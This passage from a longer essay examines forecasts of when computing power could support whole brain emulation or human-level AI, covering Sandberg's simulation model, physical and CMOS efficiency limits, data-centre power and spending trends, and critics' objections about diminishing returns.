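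Serious work on scanning begins at a random date within thirty years of the paper. Sandberg regards scanning as an engineering project comparable to the human genome project, and draws its duration from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. About one draw in six is negative, and he drops the minus sign, which raises the average to nearly twelve years. Neuroscience starts on the same date, but its duration has a standard deviation of thirty years because he considers it the hardest part to predict.

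The model covers one emulation running in real time. Sandberg ignored memory because he expected computers to have enough storage many years before they had enough speed. Speed has instead grown ahead of memory, as El Capitan's shortage of memory shows. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay that draws on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, reaches a similar result for AI chips. With the known tricks for saving arithmetic, one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses.

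### An S-curve in the exponent

For the hardware trend, Sandberg used Koh and Magee's historical data on MIPS per dollar. In each run, he drew a sample the same size as the dataset, with replacement, so some points appeared more than once and others not at all. He then fitted an S-curve to the sample. Repeating this gave a range of possible futures, each with its own ceiling.

The S-curve describes the logarithm of computing power rather than computing power itself. This follows from how the fitted curves behave. An ordinary logistic curve grows fastest, in percentage terms, at the very beginning, so it could never reproduce a period in which growth sped up. Sandberg's curves do. He also mentions that a few of them came out as straight lines, which on a logarithmic chart means plain exponential growth. A curve of this kind can be written as

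log₁₀ M(t) = a + b / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

where M is MIPS per dollar, 10^a is the level from which growth starts, b is the number of factors of ten that computing will ever gain, c sets how abruptly growth speeds up and slows down, and d is the year of fastest growth. Before d the doubling time shrinks, and after d it lengthens. The ceiling is 10^(a + b), so an error of one in b changes the ceiling tenfold.

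The fitted ceilings are therefore extremely uncertain. By 2100, when nearly all the curves have clearly begun to level off, the median curve reaches 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar, and the middle 90% of curves range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46. The upper figure is impossible under a physical bound Sandberg cites, about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram of matter, because a dollar would buy more computation than a hundred kilograms could perform. Sandberg chose an S-curve because physical limits must eventually slow the trend, but he did not use those limits to set the ceilings.

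### The results

In runs where emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064, and half of the arrivals fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% come before 2040. In 20% of all runs, emulation never arrives, because hardware levels off below what emulation requires. Sandberg also ran the model with Nordhaus's data, which he had used in earlier versions, and with a pure exponential curve in place of the S-curve.

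| | S-curve, Koh and Magee | S-curve, Nordhaus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches the requirement | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| First quartile of arrivals | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Third quartile of arrivals | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | seldom |

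The dates cover only the runs that succeed. If failures are counted too, half of all runs on the Koh and Magee data have succeeded by about 2070, while fewer than half of the runs on Nordhaus's data ever do. The earlier median for Nordhaus's data, 2059, therefore makes that dataset look more optimistic than it is. Runs with a high requirement, which would succeed late on the Koh and Magee data, often fail on Nordhaus's data and so drop out of the median. By 2064, 40% of all runs on the Koh and Magee data have succeeded, while only 37% of those on Nordhaus's data have done so by 2074.

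The shares for the last technology to arrive also cover only successful runs. If they included failures, hardware's share would be at least 51%, the proportion of runs in which it causes failure, rather than 32%. With failures included, hardware is either the last technology to arrive or permanently inadequate in about 65% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, so the choice of data mostly affects whether inadequate hardware causes a delay or a failure.

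Sandberg thinks it matters which technology comes last because that affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can watch the cost of a human emulation fall. If neuroscience comes last, success could come suddenly after decades in which outsiders saw no progress. If scanning comes last, there may be many copies of a few scanned people.

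Runs limited by hardware tend to finish later than the others. One reason is that an S-curve in the exponent flattens near its ceiling, so curves that only just clear the requirement reach it very slowly. A run may finish early for several reasons, such as the brain needing little detail to simulate, or the project being fast, well funded or lucky with its hardware.

### Why the exponential arrives later

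No run of the exponential version fails, because the curve has no ceiling, but the median arrival is 51 years later than with the S-curve. An exponential has only one growth rate, so when Sandberg fitted it to all the data, it followed the slow long-run average and missed the faster growth after 2000. The S-curve could bend upwards to match that growth, and it projected the faster rate decades ahead before flattening.

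Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had already found in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) that a single exponential fits these data badly. They took six of Koh and Magee's series, including MIPS per dollar, and kept only the points that set a new record. In all six, doubling times had shrunk over the decades, and statistical tests rejected constant exponential growth. A hyperbola and a pair of exponentials joined at a break both fit better. A double exponential fit nearly as well as those two, and the differences were too small to show which of the three was best.

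All these curves run close together through the historical data and then "diverge wildly", as Nagy and colleagues put it. They found no slowdown in the data that would show where a ceiling lies, so the ceilings in Sandberg's model come mainly from his decision to fit a function that has one.

Data since then do not support growth as fast as Sandberg's S-curves project. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* extended the Koh and Magee series with newer processors and found that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially, though growth in memory chip capacity per dollar had begun to slow. In the AI era, price-performance has grown tenfold every six to eight years. Sandberg's median curve requires a tenfold gain about every four and a half years, on average, to get from 2007 commodity prices to its level in 2100, even with the slowdown included.

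### A probable mix-up of units

The exponential date of 2115 is suspiciously late. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 commodity forecast, which was also exponential, $1 million would buy enough computing power for level 5 in 2068. The 2014 budgets are larger, which should have made the date earlier. A lower long-run growth rate explains part of the difference, but a confusion between FLOP/s and MIPS probably explains more.

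Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10^27 MIPS, which he equates with roughly the proteome level, where a model tracks the brain's proteins. On the 2008 scale this is level 7, between level 6 at 10^25 FLOP/s and level 9 at 10^30. 10^27 FLOP/s would fit in that range, but 10^27 MIPS is a million times higher and exceeds level 9. If he entered the 2008 requirements as MIPS without converting them, every run of the simulation required a million times too much computing power.

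The share of runs that fail can serve as a check. With the conversion and the middle budget of $32 million, level 5 requires about 3 × 10^8 MIPS per dollar. More than 95% of the S-curves exceed that by 2100, so a 20% failure rate would be hard to explain. Without the conversion, level 5 would require 3 × 10^14 MIPS per dollar. Many more of the curves fall short of that, so a failure rate near 20% is roughly what one would expect.

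The Nordhaus results fit this explanation less well. Their median curve reaches 6.4 × 10^8 in 2100, in a similar unit, which is about twice the correctly converted requirement, so a failure rate of about half is unsurprising. A millionfold error should have made the failure rate much higher. Sandberg may have handled the units differently in the earlier version.

If the error is there, correcting it would bring the hardware dates on the exponential trend forward by about forty years and cut the 20% failure rate substantially. The S-curves grow too fast, which has the opposite effect, so the two problems partly cancel. For comparison, a projection from Colossus at recent growth rates suggests that $32 million would buy enough computing power for level 5 between about 2048 and 2059 at 16-bit precision, or between 2055 and 2069 at 64-bit. Sandberg's median of 2064 is therefore still reasonable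 for the central case, though partly by luck.

### How many emulations a million dollars would buy

Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million would run on the day the first one becomes possible. He calls this number "overshoot", but it doesn't measure how far the ceiling on computing power is above what an emulation requires. He estimates that an emulation begins to compete economically with a human worker when $1 million can run one emulation.

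When hardware is the last thing to arrive, the project's whole budget buys exactly one emulation. This means $1 million buys 1 emulation if the budget is $1 million, and 0.001 if the budget is $1 billion. The figure cannot be higher than 1, because a project that could afford two emulations could have afforded one earlier.

When scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers get cheaper in the meantime, and the number of emulations can be enormous. In the densest region of the results, which holds half of the runs, it stays below 1,000. But a quarter of runs reach several billion, and a tenth reach 10^16, which is more than a million emulations for every person alive. The largest numbers arise when emulating a brain requires surprisingly little detail and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg is unsure how plausible they are, and they depend on hardware curves that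 physics rules out.

A smaller surplus would still matter. If a million dollars of hardware could run 1,000 emulations, each would cost $1,000 in hardware, and employers could copy one trained mind as often as they had work for it. The hardware's owners could also use the spare computing power to run a few emulations much faster than real time, until a brain's work could no longer be divided among more processors.

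### Hanson's objection to the floor

Robin Hanson, whom Sandberg thanks for encouraging the model, welcomed it but thought its hardware curve was badly wrong. A ceiling on computing power per dollar is also a floor on the cost of computing. In the early version that Hanson read, the typical cost came close to its floor by about 2040 and never fell again. He accepted that physical quantities have limits and that progress may slow down, but not that costs would soon stop falling forever while growing a brain in a womb was still cheaper than building an equivalent device in a factory. Brains are far from optimised, so he saw no reason why factories should never catch up. He also objected to the model's fixed budget, which implies that the economy stops growing too.

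The objection is strong against the claim that these runs would never succeed. If budgets grew by 3% a year, they would increase tenfold every 78 years, so a run in which the hardware levels off a thousand times short of the requirement would succeed about 230 years later. Many of the runs that Sandberg counts as failures would therefore succeed, but very late.

The argument is weaker as a claim about cost. A protein does no arithmetic to behave as it does, while a computer must do a great deal to predict that behavior. Emulating a brain in fine detail could therefore remain more expensive than growing one, even if electronics could do the same mental work cheaply by other methods. This makes the failures in Sandberg's model plausible as failures of emulation, but it gives no reason to think that human-level machines of other designs would be too expensive.

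In his appendix on exponential growth, Sandberg concedes much of Hanson's point. He describes the S-curve as a pessimistic assumption, because physical limits need not set a minimum price and a rich enough civilisation could afford vast amounts of computing. When he removed the minimum price, emulation became certain but came much later. Hanson's objection therefore counts against the 20% and 51% failure rates more than against the dates for this century, which depend on how fast costs fall before any minimum matters.

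On a curve with both the recent speed-up and no floor, arrival would be early as well as certain. Sandberg tried joining several exponentials but found that this left too much to the modeller, who can put a break near the end of the data and then continue at almost any rate. He has also considered asking experts for the upper limits of computing and drawing the ceiling from their answers. The ceiling would then come from stated opinion instead of an accident of curve-fitting, much as the level of detail already does.

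### Which results restate the inputs

Sandberg describes the model as in many ways "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that its results follow from the guesses he combined in it. This is most obvious for scanning and neuroscience. If work starts on average fifteen years after 2014 and scanning takes nearly twelve more, scanners arrive on average around 2041, regardless of progress in hardware. The large share of runs delayed by neuroscience follows from an assumed standard deviation of thirty years, which no data support.

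Every run also assumes that brains are computable, that a scan can capture what matters, and that neuroscientists will eventually learn to interpret the scan. Sandberg says that nobody can estimate the probability that these assumptions hold, so he leaves it out. The 80% success rate therefore estimates only how often hardware suffices, which is premise 2 for emulation, and not how likely premise 3 is.

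Only the hardware curves use historical measurements. Resampling shows how much a fit depends on which points are in the dataset, but it keeps the shape of the curve fixed. The real uncertainty is larger, because the two datasets give median values for 2100 that differ by a factor of about a trillion, and changing the shape moves the median arrival date by half a century. Sandberg warns that the 20% is not a serious bound on the probability of emulation.

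The simulation is more useful for working out what the guesses imply together. A wide spread of assumptions can still produce a fairly concentrated range of dates, with the probability of emulation rising from negligible to substantial within a few decades. Hardware can also be the main obstacle in two thirds of runs under both datasets, even though the datasets have very different ceilings. These findings would change with other inputs, but they would have been hard to predict from the inputs alone.

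Some of the inputs can now be updated. By 2026, twelve of the thirty years in which scanning work might begin have passed, so in 40% of the runs a push to scan a whole human brain is already under way. There is little sign of such a push in reality. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone in the world who works specifically on brain emulation would fit in a single workshop room, and researchers do not yet have a complete wiring diagram even for a mouse. If the start date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the remaining eighteen years, its average moves from 2029 to 2035. That delays scanning and neuroscience by six years but does not change the hardware dates.

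Sandberg also left the cost of scanning out of his model, as he acknowledged. Estimates of that cost differ by a factor of a thousand. In a talk included in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost at about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion with a faster optical method that nobody has assembled yet. Even $4 billion is more than the largest computer budget in the model. If a scan cost that much, many of the projects that Sandberg counts as successful could afford the computer but not the scan.

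## Physical, engineering and economic limits on computing power

The ceilings in Sandberg's simulation came from fitting curves to past data. Another way to estimate a ceiling is to work out how much energy computing requires and how much energy and money people can supply. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, writes a civilisation's computing power as a product of three quantities:

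C = f × P × η

P is the total power the civilisation uses, f is the share it devotes to computing, and η is the number of operations its machines perform per joule. The laws of physics limit η, but only at levels far beyond those of present machines. Engineering limits it much sooner, and the supply of electricity and money limits f × P sooner still.

### How fast matter can compute

A computer performs an operation by changing from one physical state to another that is measurably different. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change, which is shorter the more energy the system has. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a fully distinct state, where h is Planck's constant. A system going through a long series of distinct states can make at most 2E/h changes a second, so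 each extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second.

Since mass is a form of energy, the same reasoning limits the speed of a kilogram of matter. In 1962 Hans Bremermann put the limit at c²/h, where c is the speed of light, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second because he uses a shorter time per operation, h/4E. He notes that critics have accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The two figures differ by a factor of four, which is too small to affect this debate.

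Even these enormous bounds rule out the top of Sandberg's range for 2100, 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar. To reach that figure, a dollar would have to buy about 220 kg of matter computing at Bremermann's bound, even if each instruction processed only one bit.

In practice, no one could build Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer running at the physical limit. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds that gravity makes the limit a thousand times tighter for a machine whose parts work in parallel, and a billion times tighter for one that works step by step.

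Lloyd also considers ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus and electromagnetic forces performing the logic operations. A kilogram could then perform about 10^40 operations a second. A tonne could reach the 10^43 FLOP/s required for level 10 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the level that tracks every molecule in the brain. The limit on how fast matter can compute therefore doesn't undermine premise 2. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach the performance of his ultimate laptop, and thought it highly unlikely to last that long.

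### The heat from erasing a bit

Heat is a much tighter constraint. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, could therefore power at most about 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second.

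An arithmetic operation in a conventional chip erases many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, a gigawatt would support 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, which is 35 times what level 6 requires. Level 9, at 10^30 FLOP/s, would take nearly 3,000 GW, close to the world's average electricity generation of about 3,500 GW.

*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer could reach Landauer's limit only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any real computation, which has to finish in a finite time, uses more energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as benchmarks that current hardware is far from reaching. Cooling the machine doesn't get around them, because, as Sandberg points out, going from 300 kelvins to 3 lowers the limit only a hundredfold, and even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump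 the heat back out.

Landauer's limit casts doubt on far more of Sandberg's hardware curves than Bremermann's bound does. His median curve for 2100 gives 7.7 × 10^26 instructions a second per dollar. If each instruction erased only one bit, a dollar's worth of hardware would draw 2.2 megawatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $220 an hour. Sandberg's model leaves out energy costs, though his separate projections of energy efficiency increasingly approach or exceed Landauer's limit after 2050. He says that at that point either computing becomes reversible or the trend slows.

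Reversible computing avoids the limit because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy loss only for operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that lose none. In Lloyd's description, the machine draws energy from a store such as a battery for each operation and returns it afterwards. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. But correcting errors still requires erasing bits, and Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 that the best reversible designs still gave off about a hundred times as much heat as the theoretical minimum.

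### The limits of ordinary chips

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a technology that builds circuits from complementary pairs of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it can become if chips continue to discard the energy of each switch as heat. They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

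The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. Q is the energy per switch, which must be ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum for a bit to be reliable. N is the number of switches per operation, between 30 and 3,000. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between transistors. It depends on the wires' capacitance per metre (c), their average length (L), their number (assumed to have the same range as N) and the voltage (V).

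Ho and colleagues estimated the limit on energy efficiency by repeatedly drawing each quantity at random from a plausible range. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about sixteen times as much circuitry, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Given the spread of their results, the likely range is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

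Newer chips have closed little of this gap. According to Sharma, Nvidia's R200, which entered volume production in 2026, performs about 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule. That is still about 190 times below the central estimate of the limit, even though Nvidia's peak figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

Wires are probably a bigger obstacle to energy efficiency than transistors. Transistors have needed less energy as they shrank, but the capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage helps a great deal because energy use falls with the square of the voltage, but below about 0.2 volts, circuits lose more energy through leakage current than they save. Designers could also reduce the overhead around the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier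 needs. A more specialised chip could therefore be more efficient, but it would be useful for fewer tasks.

Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about eighteen years, so CMOS would reach the central estimate of its limit around 2040. Going further would require a different technology. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) proposes specialised circuits that would use between 1 and 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per operation. The H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so these circuits would be 7 to 700 times as efficient.

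The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that physics allows efficient hardware for thinking. If its work is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, it achieves 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 35 times as many as the H100. The central estimate of the limit for CMOS is higher and would allow a 20-watt chip to perform about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. As Sandberg and Bostrom say, the open question is whether people can build such hardware at an acceptable cost. Emulating a brain would take much more arithmetic, so the brain's example is weaker evidence that emulation could be as efficient.

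### What a mind would cost in electricity

Colossus performs about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and draws 300 MW, including cooling, so it performs about 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, level 4 would need 1.5 MW and level 5 would need 15 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI puts peak electricity demand at 7 GW in New Zealand and 19 GW in the Netherlands. Level 6 would need 15,000 GW, which is more than four times the world's electricity use and three quarters of all the energy people use, including fuel for transport and heating.

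Its successor is more efficient. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated in August that the newer site had the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s and 946 MW of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's November estimate was 1.5 million H100s with the same power. The two estimates imply 1.2 × 10^12 and 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule respectively, not counting the energy used for cooling.

| Requirement | Colossus, 2025 | Colossus 2, 2026 | CMOS limit, chips only | Landauer's limit, 1,000 erasures per operation |
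|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.5 kW | 0.6 to 0.9 kW | 3 W | 0.003 W |
| Level 4 (10^18) | 1.5 MW | 0.6 to 0.9 MW | 3 kW | 3 W |
| Level 5 (10^22) | 15 GW | 6 to 9 GW | 34 MW | 29 kW |
| Level 6 (10^25) | 15,000 GW | 6,000 to 9,000 GW | 34 GW | 29 MW |

These figures assume that the machines run at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which real programs seldom reach. Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic value for 2026. If all the energy people now use for any purpose went to computing at that efficiency, it would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, enough for only two emulations at level 6. All data centres together used about 0.24% of that energy in 2024.

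The price of electricity also limits how cheap computing can get, which matters for Hanson's objection to Sandberg's model. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use $3,000 of electricity over five years. Hardware could become ten times cheaper before electricity made up half the total cost. After that, cheaper chips would make little difference unless they also used less energy or energy became cheaper.

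At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an emulation on chips at the CMOS limit would use about $3,000 of electricity a year at level 4, $30 million at level 5 and $30 billion at level 6. Only the level 4 emulation could compete with an ordinary worker on cost. A government or large company could afford one at level 5 as a scientific project, but it would never be a cheap source of labour on conventional chips. An AI system that needed only 10^15 FLOP/s would cost a few dollars a year to run.

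### Power, chips and money up to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the trends of 2019 to 2025 to June 2030. The leading AI supercomputer would then contain two million chips and perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, twice the requirement for level 5. It would draw 9 GW. The hardware would cost $200 billion and the buildings about $90 billion more.

Pilz and colleagues, writing in early 2025, expected power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no industrial site had ever used that much. At the time, nobody had publicly reported a data centre above 1 GW. Operators would need permits, scarce equipment and the consent of local communities.

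Computing power has since grown faster than they projected. They had projected a machine with 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, drawing 600 MW, for June 2026. By August, Colossus 2 had about twice that speed and more than 1.5 times the power, about the level they had projected for June 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* came closer by tracking individual building projects, and forecast that the site would have 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

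Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, first with 1,037 MW in November, ahead of Colossus 2. So far companies have found ways around slow grid connections. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there.

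Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. A brain emulation running in real time would be harder to divide between sites. A level 4 emulation updates the brain's state every millisecond, and a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 km in that time.

Chip supply looks less restrictive. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that production could grow 1.3-fold to twofold a year, reaching 7.4 to 144 million AI chips in 2030. Two million chips would be 1% to 27% of that output.

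The rising cost of chip factories may become a problem later. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. If one costs $20 billion today, one built in fifty years would cost over $100 trillion, about as much as the world now produces in a year. Long before then, either costs must start rising more slowly or chipmakers must stop building more advanced factories.

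Companies can already raise money on the scale that the 2030 machine requires. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published by Fortune in October 2026, reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The projected machine and its buildings would cost $290 billion, about two fifths of the four companies' combined total.

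Whether investors will keep paying is less certain. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one place to spread. It also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. Pilz and colleagues likewise say that the trends they project can continue only if AI earns enough to justify the investment.

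### After the spending boom

Even if AI proves profitable, spending on the leading machine cannot keep growing 1.9-fold a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $200 billion in 2030 to more than the world's present annual output in about 2040. If the machine's power demand doubled every year from 9 GW, it would exceed the world's present electricity supply in about 2039. Growth in the largest machines must therefore slow during the 2030s. OpenAI's spending projections imply a slowdown from about 2028. After that, computing power would grow mainly through better chips, by perhaps 30 to 50% a year.

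A slowdown of this kind would not keep computing power below level 5. Suppose a financial crash froze spending now, and the owners of the leading site could only replace its chips every few years, with the same budget and about 1 GW of power. The site would start from 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so it would need a seven- to ninefold improvement to reach level 5. At recent rates of progress in cost and energy efficiency, it would get there by the mid-2030s. A deeper crash that cut budgets tenfold would delay this by six to nine years.

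If spending instead grew as projected until 2030 and then stopped, the maximum computing power of a 9 GW machine would depend on how far CMOS can improve. At the central estimate of the CMOS limit, its chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s if they received all the power. Cooling, memory and networking now take about half the power, so 10^24 FLOP/s is more realistic. This is a hundred times the requirement for level 5 but a tenth of the requirement for level 6.

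Lower precision could close the remaining gap if an emulation could use 4-bit numbers for most of its arithmetic. A much larger power supply could also close it, but 10^25 FLOP/s would need about 70 GW on the same assumptions. Otherwise, level 6 would require a successor to CMOS.

### The claim that limits bite near human level

Some critics argue that AI will reach its limits at about the human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicts that growth will flatten once AI reaches human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". The essay mainly argues against runaway self-improvement, but its first reason also bears on premise 2. The author says that Moore's law is slowing and that computers will therefore not get far beyond the brain's processing power, even if they match it.

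This reason is incomplete because the author declines to estimate when computers will match the brain. The coincidence argument is that computing power is unlikely to level off just above what human level requires, unless something connects the limit to that requirement.

The essay does suggest one such connection. AI systems learn from what people have written, so they might stop improving once they have absorbed it. But that would limit learning, and computing power could keep growing. In the discussion below the essay, one reader expects growth to level off far above human ability, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a brain must fit through the birth canal. The author concedes that the brain's low power consumption means there must be "huge efficiency gains" still to find.

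Despite worries about Moore's law, Sandberg and Bostrom see no strong reason to expect progress in computing to stop when the current technology reaches its limit. Computing has progressed fairly steadily through several changes of basic technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and they argue that companies with a large stake in continued growth will pay to develop the next one. They think progress is more likely to stop for commercial reasons, such as weaker demand, costlier factories or more efficient software.

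The record since 2008 supports only part of this reply. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eight possible successors to semiconductors, including superconducting logic, optical computing and molecular electronics. None has replaced CMOS in the leading machines. Growth came instead from parallel processing and the use of graphics chips for scientific work, both of which they mentioned, and from lower-precision arithmetic. Past transitions are also few, and the next one must work within physical limits that were too distant to matter before. Hutter places the ultimate limits very far from today's computers, but accepts that engineering difficulties may stop progress well before them.

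Whether computing power can pass human level without a new technology depends on how many FLOP/s human-level performance takes. If it takes 10^18 or less, the largest machines passed that level years ago. If it takes 10^22, improvements to ordinary chips should be enough, even with little further growth in spending. The critics' case is strongest if it takes around 10^25 or more, because limits on money, electricity and CMOS could then each stop growth below that level.

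## Whether enough computing power brings human-level ability

The largest machines already have enough computing power to match a human brain, by several estimates of what a brain requires. Premise 3 is that people with enough computing power will build human-level machines. Critics attacked this premise long before anyone could test it, and the AI systems of 2026 now provide some evidence about it.

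### Faster hardware and faster thought

The philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland object that faster hardware does not amount to faster thought. Doubling a processor's speed halves the time a program takes to run, but it doesn't enable the program to think if it couldn't before. Toby Walsh makes a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, where he adapts an example from Vinge to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

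The objection holds for a fixed program, but AI developers seldom use additional computing power to run the same program faster. They usually train a larger network, or train it on more examples, in the same number of weeks. In Walsh's example, this corresponds to giving the dog a larger brain or a longer education. Walsh himself says that the advances in speech and image recognition before 2016 came largely from larger data sets and deeper neural networks, which need more processing power. He quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, as saying that earlier networks broke no records in speech recognition because "they were not big enough".

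The objection does not apply to whole brain emulation. An accurate emulation already runs a program that thinks, so faster hardware would make it think faster.

Walsh also points out that some problems grow harder so quickly that even exponential growth in computing power is not enough to solve them, and that no computer can solve the problems that mathematicians call undecidable. These limits are real, but people cannot solve such problems either, so a machine does not have to solve them to reach human level.

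### Linear gains from exponential computing

In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten raised a more quantitative objection on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He plotted the strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, even though the hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten suspected that designing better machines has similarly diminishing returns.

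Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

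Both men are arguing against an intelligence explosion, and linear gains would be a serious problem for that idea. But the argument from sufficient acceleration requires only that AI pass human level, and a straight line that keeps rising will pass any fixed level. Chess programs passed human level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Felten calculates that if machine design is like chess, machine intelligence will grow slightly faster than linearly, which would also be enough.

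Linear gains make the requirement H much harder to estimate. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a program's rating. A program 1,000 points below human level needs twenty doublings, or a millionfold increase in computing power. If the true gap is 2,000 points, it needs forty doublings, or a trillionfold increase. A twofold error in estimating the gap therefore becomes a millionfold error in H, which could put H above the ceiling.

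Linear gains in ability also depend on continued exponential growth in computing power. If computing power began to grow by a fixed amount each year, each doubling would take longer than the last, and ability would improve more and more slowly.

Walsh describes a worse possibility, in which gains shrink towards zero. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, the system never gets beyond doubling its original intelligence. If that limit were below human level, no amount of computing power would bring human-level ability. Walsh notes that learning algorithms often stop improving on a particular task, and that further tuning doesn't help. This pattern would refute premise 3 for a given method, though researchers could still find a better one. To tell whether gains are running out, researchers can check whether AI systems are still improving at the things they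 do badly.

### Software that arrives late

*Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, considers what would happen if hardware passed the brain's processing power before programmers knew how to write human-level software. The argument from sufficient acceleration still holds despite such a delay, because premise 3 sets no deadline. A long delay would even give the first human-level program more hardware to run on, as in the runs of Sandberg's simulation where neuroscience comes last.

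The Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but nothing like a human-level machine followed. By late 2026, the largest AI site was about 1.5 million times as fast. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind, Vinge was right to expect that hardware would have to become much more powerful than a brain before the software worked.

However, part of this lag is only apparent, because developers also need computing power to train a system, and training takes far more than running it. The lag would be much stronger evidence against premise 3 if it lasted through decades of abundant training hardware, but no such period has yet passed.

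### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Chalmers defines human level by the behaviour of an average human, and no single test measures this.

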